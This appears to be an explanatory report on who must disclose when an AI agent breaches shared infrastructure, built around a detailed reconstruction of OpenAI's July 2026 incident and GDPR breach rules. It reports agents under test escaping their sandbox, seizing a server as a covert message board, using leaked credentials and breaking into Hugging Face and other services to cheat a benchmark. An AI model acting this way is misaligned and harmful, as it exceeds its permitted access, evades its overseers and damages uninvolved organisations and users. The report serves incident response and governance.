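# Who Must Report When an AI Agent Breaches Shared Infrastructure: Disclosure Duties of Cloud Providers, AI Developers and Affected Third Parties

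## The parties to an incident and the parts of a reporting duty

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using other computer services. Companies often run agents on shared infrastructure, which includes rented servers, hosted databases, and public stores of software and data. An agent that escapes its intended environment can pass through the systems of four or five organisations within days, and each organisation sees only its own logs. When agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they also got into four accounts on four other outside services, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Laws and contracts determine which organisations must report such an event, to whom and how fast, and many of them predate concerns about such agents.

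*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) describes ordinary security reporting as covering cases where a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and harms its operator. AI safety reporting instead covers harm that an AI system does to people outside it. An agent that breaks into a third party's server causes both kinds of incident, even if no one intended harm. The third party has had a security incident, while the developer has had a safety incident and probably a security incident too, because its own containment failed.

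### Who is involved

The agent operator is the organisation running the agent when it acts. During a test this is usually the AI developer; once the agent is on sale, it is more often a customer. An infrastructure provider rents out computing, storage or hosting that many customers share, and a tenant is one of those customers, running its own software or keeping its own data on the provider's machines. A software vendor wrote a program that one of the other parties uses, and the agent may get in through a flaw in that program, though the vendor may have no contact with the machines or the data. The parties also include the organisation broken into and the people whose data it holds, who have no logs and learn of the incident only if somebody tells them. An affected third party is anyone harmed or exposed by an agent they neither ran nor invited.

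One company can fill several of these roles. Suppose an AI lab tests an agent on servers that it rents from a cloud company. The agent reaches the open internet by exploiting a flaw in a commercial program that the lab uses to fetch software packages. It then finds a code-running service that a small design studio set up on the same cloud company's machines and left without a password. It uses the studio's account to break into a firm that runs appointment bookings for dental clinics, and copies a file of patients' names and phone numbers.

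| In the example | Roles | What its own records show |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Developer, agent operator, tenant | The agent's commands and reasoning, but little about the systems at the far end |
| Cloud company | Infrastructure provider | Traffic and usage on two customers' accounts |
| Maker of the package program | Software vendor | Nothing, until someone tells it about the flaw |
| Design studio | Tenant, affected third party | Unfamiliar jobs running on its account |
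| Booking firm | Organisation broken into, provider to the clinics | A break-in from the studio's address, and a copied file |
| Clinics | Tenants of the booking firm | Nothing |
| Patients | People whose data the firm holds | Nothing |

The studio's only fault was leaving a service open, but to the booking firm the attack appeared to come from the studio. Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinics are probably controllers here and the booking firm their processor, so even if the booking firm discovers the theft, the duty to notify patients may fall on the clinics.

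Of all these parties, the cloud company has the widest view. The US standards institute NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a service provider may detect malicious activity sooner than its customers because it can correlate events across all of them. But the contract that divides security tasks between provider and customer (the shared-responsibility model) can also restrict what the provider may pass on to other customers, even in sanitised form. Lowenstein Sandler advises clients to ask their cloud vendors whether the contract requires notice when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches them, which suggests that such clauses are not standard.

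Even a cloud provider willing to share what it knows would have only part of the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of an AI incident are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, none of which can see them all. Automated monitors also miss some incidents within a single company. The paper cites Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services. The reasons for an agent's behaviour are even harder to determine from outside. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs, chiefly activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. It notes that incident databases built on public information usually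 lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. In the example, only the lab can explain why the agent went to the booking firm, and only the booking firm can work out whose phone numbers the agent took.

### What a duty is made of

Any duty to disclose, whether in a statute or a contract, has six parts: who must report, what triggers the duty, the deadline, who receives the report, what it must contain, and the protection or penalty attached. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a similar scheme of seven dimensions for designing reporting systems, starting with the policy goal. Starting there is sensible because a rule meant to warn victims will differ in nearly every other part from one meant to inform a regulator.

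The duty to report can fall on the organisation that suffered the intrusion or on the organisation whose system caused it. Breach notification law mostly puts it on the first. The law firm HSF Kramer stresses that the victim remains the regulated party, with its own security open to scrutiny, whoever or whatever the attacker was. It treats the EU AI Act as distinctive because the Act puts a reporting obligation on the provider of the model. Putting the duty on the organisation whose system caused the intrusion is harder when customers run the agents, because two or three companies may fit the description "the company responsible for the agent". Pustozerova and colleagues note that an agent may act with a particular user's permissions or under a separate identity, and that the fault may lie with whoever started the task, with poisoned data, with a malicious tool or with the way someone deployed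 the agent.

The trigger is the set of facts that must exist before the duty arises. It can be very wide. The NIST guidance defines a cybersecurity incident to include any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policy, so the lab in the example has an incident as soon as its agent leaves the test environment. Other triggers require actual harm, or a finding about what the AI system was doing and how much danger this revealed. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object to triggers that require such a finding, because the necessary facts often emerge only through the investigation that a report would prompt. Companies, for their part, reasonably want to know when they are covered. A 2023 US Department of Homeland Security report, summarised by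 the law firm Wiley in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, recommended that agencies state objective criteria for when an obligation arises. A trigger such as "the agent obtained access to a computer belonging to someone else" meets both concerns, because it is objective and the operator can establish it early. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume of reports from a wide trigger burdens both the companies filing them and the authorities reading them.

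The clock is the time limit together with the event that starts it, and the event matters as much as the length of the limit. Suppose the agent copies the patient file on a Saturday, the booking firm's staff notice an odd login on Monday, and on Wednesday they conclude that the file was taken. A three-day limit expires on Tuesday if it runs from the theft, on Thursday if it runs from the first suspicion, and on the following Saturday if it runs from the conclusion. A limit of a few days that ran from the intrusion itself would usually expire before anyone detected the intruder. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the global median dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside before detection, at 14 days for its 2025 investigations. The Homeland Security report recommended starting the clock when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, according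 to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). Under that wording, the booking firm could argue over whether the clock started on Monday or Wednesday, but it could not wait until it was certain.

A report due soon after an incident will contain little information, and a good reporting duty allows for this. Sidhu and colleagues propose linked initial, follow-up and final reports, with each entry marked as known, estimated or unknown. The initial report would need only the system involved, how it was being used, the type and rough extent of harm, and the suspected cause. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the report from what a company should keep and give investigators on request. There is also a security reason for this separation, since Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into a company because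 the law obliges it to report, hoping that the filing will reveal confidential details.

The last part of a reporting duty is what happens to organisations that report and to those that don't. Penalties for failing to report are more familiar than protections for reporting, which are usually modelled on aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions US aviation systems that give limited immunity from enforcement to encourage voluntary reports, while Pustozerova and colleagues point to European rules that combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a commercial case for confidentiality, since a developer may withhold a report for fear that the public will associate it with unsafe agents. That is a good reason to keep a report out of the newspapers but a poor reason not to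 tell the booking firm, so a duty that protects the reporter should specify which kind of confidentiality it permits.

### Authority, affected party, public

A report to an authority is a filing with a regulator or another government body, and is often confidential. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) says governments can use these reports to warn similar organisations, direct a response, and learn how much harm incidents do. The BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) explains that such filings are one of the main ways financial supervisors learn of disruptions at the firms they oversee, though different authorities developed their approaches independently. For AI, Arnold and Llerena give the further reason that developers know more about their systems than governments do. They also insist that a report is useful only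 if it reaches an agency with the authority and expertise to act on it.

Notice to the affected party is a direct warning to an organisation or person whose systems or data the agent reached. The studio needs this warning so it can close its open service, the booking firm so it can change its passwords and look for whatever the agent left behind, and the patients so they can be wary of a caller who knows the date of their next appointment. These steps quickly become less useful if the notice is delayed.

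Public disclosure is a statement open to everyone, such as a company post or a stock-market filing. It reaches affected people whom nobody has identified yet, and it lets customers, investors and outside researchers judge the company's account. It is a weak substitute for notice, because victims would have to recognise themselves in a statement that may not name them.

The NIST guidance divides incident communication a little differently, into coordination among those handling the incident, notification, public communication, and the usually voluntary sharing of threat information. Its "notification" category groups affected customers, employees, partners and regulators together, which is too broad for an incident that crosses several organisations. A lab could send a regulator a complete and punctual report without ever contacting the booking firm, and the regulator might have no duty to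 pass the warning on.

### Knowing of an intrusion and knowing whose it was

Awareness means knowing that an intrusion has happened, and attribution means working out whose agent, or which attacker, caused it. When an agent escapes, different companies tend to hold these two pieces of knowledge at first. The booking firm learns of the intrusion first but may never be able to attribute it alone, while the lab holds the logs that would settle attribution but may not know that anything happened outside its own systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced its intrusion without having identified the attacker, and five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

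Organisations often learn of an incident from outside. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an external party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%. An agent that broke in to finish a test has no ransom to demand, so notice from the attacker will generally be missing, which makes reports from third parties more important. Nelson and colleagues recommend that every organisation have a way for third parties to report possible incidents. Their example, in which someone contacts an organisation to say that one of its systems is attacking theirs, matches the lab's situation.

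A reporting duty can depend on awareness of a breach or on knowing who caused it. For the organisation broken into, awareness is the right basis, because the patients' exposure is the same whoever copied the file. HSF Kramer describes UK and EU data protection law as starting the clock when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, even if it is still investigating, and allowing it to provide further information in phases. An operator's duty to warn the organisation its agent entered depends in practice on attribution, or at least a strong suspicion, because the operator doesn't know there is anyone to warn until it connects its agent with the break-in.

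If the reporting period starts only when an operator links the incident to its agent, the operator has an incentive to check its logs less often, because finding the link later also delays the deadline. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with duties that arise only from a risk assessment, where a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it if the law sets no minimum standard. A reporting duty that depends on attribution probably also needs a duty to monitor agents and follow up complaints from outsiders.

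Attribution also helps victims in ways that awareness alone can't. HSF Kramer notes that tracing an intrusion to an identifiable operator may let the victim recover its losses, which is rarely possible against anonymous attackers. The operator's logs may also show where else the agent went. Once the lab has matched its agent to the booking firm, it can search for the studio and any other organisations the agent reached, including those that have noticed nothing.

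### Telling a vendor about a flaw

Incident disclosure describes an event, including which system someone broke into, when, and what data they took, while vulnerability disclosure describes a flaw in a product. The person who finds the flaw usually tells the vendor privately so that the vendor can fix it before attackers learn of it. The flaw may then receive a public number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The vendor needs the technical details but not the identities of the victims. Keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready is normally desirable, whereas delay in warning the victims of an incident harms them.

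A flaw can be reported to a vendor without the breached company being notified, and the reverse is also true. The studio's open service was a mistake in its own settings, so there is no vendor to tell. The flaw in the package program should be reported to its maker, and every company using the program benefits from the repair, but the booking firm would not learn from that report that an agent has been in its files. The distinction mattered in practice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the company had told the software company JFrog by 8 July about a flaw in a program OpenAI's agents had exploited, and Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes later listed eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI. According to Lowenstein Sandler's chronology, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July.

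## The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where AI developers store and share public and private models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Without instructions from OpenAI to do so, the agents left the sandbox and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

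OpenAI developed and operated these agents. It was also a Hugging Face customer, which affected how the two companies first spoke about the break-in. The main public sources are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July; its technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026); and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Where accounts differ on a date, OpenAI's report is the best guide because it came last and times most events to the minute.

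### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. In May, agents in training runs began using Artifactory to leave notes for one another, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet. An internal team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour at about that time. Also on 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords for software, exposed on the internet. They used these tokens to set up a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking the May activity to the July breach, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they got into Hugging Face's own servers.

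On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory, a shared server, as a message board and a route through the network. No test called for either use, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They may have thought the test was going to plan, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack things. The agents had also taken administrator control of the server on the evening of 26 June, and they kept it for nine days.

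Heavy agent traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken full control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. OpenAI took the server offline the same day, told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to the technical report, the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders of this response, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server went into service.

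Other accounts date the notice to JFrog differently. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists it under 8 July, in an entry that sums up several days of repairs. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists it under 4 July. The technical report's date of 6 July is the most plausible, because responders only found the compromise on 5 July.

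### Two investigations of one intrusion

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet and used it as a base for the rest of the intrusion. The same day, they began storing files in a user's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 10 July, they found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and shared them with one another. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 of those servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

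Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Its timeline says the agents were inside its own infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. That agrees with OpenAI's log, since 04:38 on 11 July to 14:14 on 13 July is about 58 hours. The record starts earlier because it includes the agents' preparations elsewhere. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's interactive replay of the timeline, shows the activity beginning in a third party's sandbox. The first takeover of the Modal application that OpenAI confirmed came six hours after the start of Hugging Face's record, probably because Hugging Face is counting the attempts that preceded it.

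Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate security signals from noise. On Thursday 16 July, it announced that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday the 13th, when the recorded actions end. It said an autonomous agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it did not know which model had driven the agent. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". It had told law enforcement, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their recent account activity.

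OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July (16 July, according to Willison) to ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out.

Two days later, on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's research systems, and responders began shutting down ExploitGym runs that afternoon. They did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in the Organization 1 account, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had shown that the intruder had them. It said it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1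 account. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same event and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

The intervals below are based on the dates and times in OpenAI's technical report, except for the end of the recorded actions, which comes from Hugging Face, and the date the press named Modal.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
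| OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | Alert that started the main response, 19 July | About 54 days |
| On-call staff let the run continue, 27 June | Agents obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | OpenAI tells JFrog of the flaw, 6 July | 1 day |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 11½ days |
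| Agents take over the Modal application, 9 July | Press names Modal, 28 July | 19 days |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Last recorded action in Hugging Face, 13 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |

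OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the breach, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. If a company with weaker monitoring had missed the break-in, the agents would have had its credentials for all nine days.

### What happened to the other parties

Hugging Face's customers had the most at stake, and OpenAI's technical report gives a fuller account of what happened to their data than Hugging Face could on 16 July. The agents read selected rows from private datasets and took private archives, including a 731 MB file from one user's account that belonged to CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from the group behind ExploitGym. The data described in the report is mostly test material, but the agents also pulled limited results from a database and held credentials for other databases. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another put an encrypted copy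 of a private 16 MB archive in a public dataset. So when Hugging Face assessed who might have seen its customers' data, it couldn't assume that only OpenAI had received it.

JFrog had no logs of the incident because OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, separate from JFrog's cloud service. JFrog therefore depended on OpenAI to learn that the product had flaws. The notice of 6 July covered a flaw that the agents had exploited in June, and the agents then escaped through different ones. OpenAI reported those too and worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and check the fixes. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described the product only as third-party software that acts as a proxy for package registries. It named Artifactory in an update on 28 July, and Willison noted the same day that this confirmed the product's identity. Withholding the name for a week is consistent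 with ordinary vulnerability disclosure.

Modal's position was harder to classify. It rents computing to customers who run their own code, and one customer had put up a CyberGym application that let anyone on the internet run code. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told reporters that the agents had come in through this open interface and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg story. OpenAI's technical report gives the same account. Under the shared-responsibility model, the lapse was the customer's. But the agents' base for the campaign was on Modal's machines, and Modal was the obvious route to the customer. OpenAI's report gives no date on which OpenAI told Modal and mentions no alert at Modal.

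Modal's identity became public in stages. Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July mentioned an insecure sandbox at a third-party provider, and OpenAI's update the next day mentioned an account that its agents had used as a relay. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Reuters, citing Bubna, named Modal as the provider later on 28 July. OpenAI used the name in its August report. Stanciuc writes that the agents reached Modal after Hugging Face and that the customer was running ExploitGym. The technical report puts Modal first and identifies the application as CyberGym. The order matters for disclosure because an alert from Modal or its customer on 9 July would have come two days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

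Neither OpenAI nor Modal named the customer when the story broke. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg that he didn't know who had set up the application, but that whoever it was had failed to secure it. Like the design studio in the earlier example, the customer needed an early warning, because closing the application would have removed the agents' base.

Even the technical report does not name Organization 1. The agents got into one user's account there with a credential that had already leaked onto the internet, and they kept stolen credentials and other working files in it from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no sign that they affected the service beyond that account. Some of the files were publicly accessible, and after the 19 July alert OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove them. The account held the evidence that connected the two investigations,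 although neither Organization 1 nor its user had any reason to link it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI said in its 28 July update that its agents had used one of the four accounts on other services as a relay and another for storage. They had only read from the other two and had not used them to attack Hugging Face. The relay was presumably the Modal application, and the storage account the Organization 1 account. The descriptions don't fully match, since OpenAI said all four accounts involved exposed credentials but later reported that the Modal application required no login. The two read-only services have still not been named. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that its agents had used in other evaluations. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found another break-in by Claude that an earlier review of its tests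 had missed.

The agents used other people's credentials, including the 14 Hugging Face tokens found on 10 July and the six used in May. OpenAI undertook to notify "service owners directly", which means the companies running the services, so an individual account holder would hear only if the company passed the warning on. Hugging Face's general advice of 16 July to replace tokens covered its own users, but they couldn't learn from it whether an agent had used their account. The agents also took dozens of keys to third parties' services from Hugging Face's servers. The companies behind those services may also be victims, but OpenAI's report neither names them nor describes any warning to them.

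### Why the link took until 20 July

OpenAI had three chances to uncover the problem before its agents entered Hugging Face: the sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June and the compromise it found on 5 July. Different people handled each, and what one group knew did not reach the next. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its blog post of the same day it writes that they "should have". The second wording is fairer, because by 5 July the company knew that agents in a hacking test had seized one of its own servers, and it let the same kind of test resume two days later.

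OpenAI explains that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security incidents, which was part of the problem. The responders on 5 July treated what they found as a security problem. They removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw. These were sensible repairs to a server, but they didn't show why agents with separate tasks were exchanging messages, or whether any had already reached someone else's systems. Timing may also have contributed, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends.

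Escalating the May sighting might have led OpenAI to notify outsiders well before July. A team that followed up the unauthorised internet access would have had good reason to check where the agents had gone, and the logs would have led it to the six Hugging Face tokens. Under the objective trigger suggested earlier, that an agent obtained access to someone else's computer, OpenAI had a reportable event on 26 May but hadn't looked for it. Stopping the single run on 27 June would probably have achieved less, because the agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs after the server's repair.

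Between 16 and 20 July, the two companies investigated the same intrusion separately. Hugging Face's public post described an AI agent attacking from short-lived sandboxes over a weekend, and OpenAI had seen its own agents attack a server less than two weeks earlier. This resemblance was not enough to connect the two attacks, and the post included no technical identifiers, such as server or account names, that another company could search for in its logs. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked about its own data, and nothing in the technical report suggests that the companies compared evidence.

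If they had, they might have found the link three days sooner. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's server, although no published account gives the date when investigators noticed it, and they may not have recognised whose it was. A company that doesn't know who attacked it also has reason to hesitate before giving its evidence to every customer who calls, because publishing its findings may help the attacker. The practical answer is probably to share a short list of identifiers with organisations that run agents on a large scale and ask each of them to search its logs. OpenAI would then have had something specific to check on 17 July.

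The comparison that settled attribution came about partly through luck and partly through the responders' prompt work. According to the technical report, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the 19 July alert, and those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Had the agents stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have continued to regard itself as a possible victim. After the alert, responders searched the agents' storage, found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company the same day. They wanted only to have the credentials replaced, but learned from the reply that OpenAI was responsible for the breach. Hugging Face might also have traced the server name in time.

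Outside reviewers have not tested OpenAI's account of its own escalation. The AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that some 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They therefore made no findings on detection or escalation. Nearly all of their data came from 7 to 13 July, a period that excluded the May sighting and the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but OpenAI remains the only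 source for why its staff let the run continue.

### What worked

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after the intruder's last recorded action, without waiting to learn who was responsible. It explained what it didn't yet know and told users what to do in the meantime. The public post prompted OpenAI to get in touch the next day, though OpenAI asked the wrong question. Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials it knew the intruder held, so the match could be found when OpenAI got in touch.

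Hugging Face's investigators managed this even though the first commercial AI models they tried refused to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from an attack, and other victims are likely to meet the same obstacle. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what it estimates would usually take days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. A victim without the staff or hardware to run its own model would have had less evidence of its own to compare with OpenAI's on 20 July.

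OpenAI acted quickly once it knew whom to notify. It told JFrog of the first flaw within about a day of opening the incident, told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the agents as its own, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Security teams routinely report flaws to vendors, with a known recipient and an accepted form, but no such routine existed for telling unrelated organisations that a test had escaped into their systems.

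OpenAI's first public statement gave few details. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing pressure on the company and quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published far more than OpenAI. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points, although OpenAI had contributed to the report. OpenAI's full account came 36 days after its first statement. That delay seems defensible for a technical reconstruction, but much less so for notifying anyone who needed to know whether an agent had used their account.

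Little is publicly known about reports to authorities. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI's technical report describes the company's work with outside lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and a safety committee of its board, but does not mention any filing with a public authority.

### OpenAI's changes to its incident response

OpenAI's revised plan mainly addresses the failures of May to July. It adds a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that depart from what the developer intended, to the company's existing AI safety incident plan. Certain events will trigger escalation according to their severity, including when agents try to get past a boundary, coordinate with each other without authorisation or bypass a third party's security. The procedure will specify which teams must be involved and who may pause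 a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. If it had applied on 27 June, the decision to let the agents continue should have gone beyond the on-call staff.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which it had not applied to the ExploitGym runs. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations if nobody responds. The company calculates that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the agents took over the Modal application almost two days before that breach, so the page might still have come too late for Modal's customer.

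On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud. The pause rule's 30-minute limit would have required a pause by about 12:33, which suggests that it could have stopped the agents before they read the secrets. The comparison is imperfect, because the alert came from a different monitoring tool and responders needed time to connect it with ExploitGym.

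The plan is much less precise about notifying outsiders. It lists "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" among the decisions that need a clear owner, alongside pausing and restoring systems. It doesn't set a time limit for those notices, define when they are appropriate, or specify whether OpenAI should warn an account holder directly or leave that to the service. A responder who followed the plan on 9 July would have had half an hour to decide whether to stop the agents, but no deadline for telling Modal.

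## Data breach notification law: the GDPR and US state statutes

OpenAI's revised plan sets no deadline for warning outsiders, but data protection law has long set reporting deadlines for organisations that lose control of personal data. In Europe the main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and remains in British law as the UK GDPR. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so companies there follow state breach statutes. Both systems require the organisations that hold the data to report breaches, and neither clearly provides for an intruder that is willing to cooperate.

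### What counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The definition does not require an attacker, so an employee who leaves an unencrypted USB stick on a train has caused a breach. HSF Kramer, writing about the July intrusion, points out that the test has never required a human perpetrator. The booking firm in the earlier example therefore has the same duties whether a thief or an AI lab's escaped agent copied its patients' phone numbers.

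The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU member states. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish breaches of confidentiality (someone sees data they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data they shouldn't) and availability (data is lost or inaccessible). An agent can cause an availability breach without reading any data. On 4 July, agent traffic knocked out OpenAI's package server, causing an outage in a research network. The same overload at a hospital could make medical records inaccessible and force staff to cancel operations, which is the EDPB's example of a temporary outage that puts people at risk. Its contrasting example is a media company that can't send out its newsletter for a few hours.

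The GDPR protects only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A personal data breach is one kind of security incident. An AI agent that steals source code or hijacks someone else's computing power may cause a serious security incident without causing a personal data breach.

### Articles 33 and 34

The main duties fall on the controller (the clinics, in the earlier example). Article 33(1) requires a controller to report a breach to its data protection authority promptly, and within 72 hours of learning of it if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must explain why. The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the controller's response, and give approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible. The controller can send this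 information in phases.

Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The article sets no limit in hours. If the breach carries some risk, but not a high one, the controller has to notify only the authority. The authority can disagree with the controller's assessment and order it to inform people. It can also fine a controller up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for failing to notify.

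The processor has a simpler duty under Article 33(2), which is to tell the controller without undue delay once it becomes aware of a breach. The EDPB stresses that the processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred before doing so, because assessing the risk is the controller's job.

The notification deadline runs from when a controller becomes "aware" of a breach, which the EDPB defines as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. This is a little later than the "reasonably believes" standard in the US Homeland Security report, and it allows a short investigation after the first alert. If the booking firm in the earlier example had been a controller and had investigated promptly, its deadline would have run from the Wednesday, when its staff concluded that someone had taken the file. If a controller ignores an alert, the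 authority may treat its inaction as a failure to notify, which gives organisations that hold personal data less reason to avoid investigating.

### How the delays add up

The 72-hour limit applies only to the last organisation in the reporting chain. Suppose the booking firm, as the clinics' processor, keeps its patient database with a hosting company, which becomes a further processor. The GDPR requires the booking firm to pass its data protection obligations on to the host by contract, so the host reports to the booking firm and the booking firm reports to the clinics.

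| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 5 September, 10:00 | An escaped agent copies the patient file | 0 |
| Monday 7 September, 10:00 | The host's staff notice an unusual export | 2 |
| Tuesday 8 September, 10:00 | The host confirms a breach | 3 |
| Thursday 10 September, 10:00 | The host tells the booking firm | 5 |
| Monday 14 September, 10:00 | The booking firm works out whose patients are in the file and tells the clinics | 9 |
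| Thursday 17 September, 10:00 | The clinics' 72 hours end | 12 |

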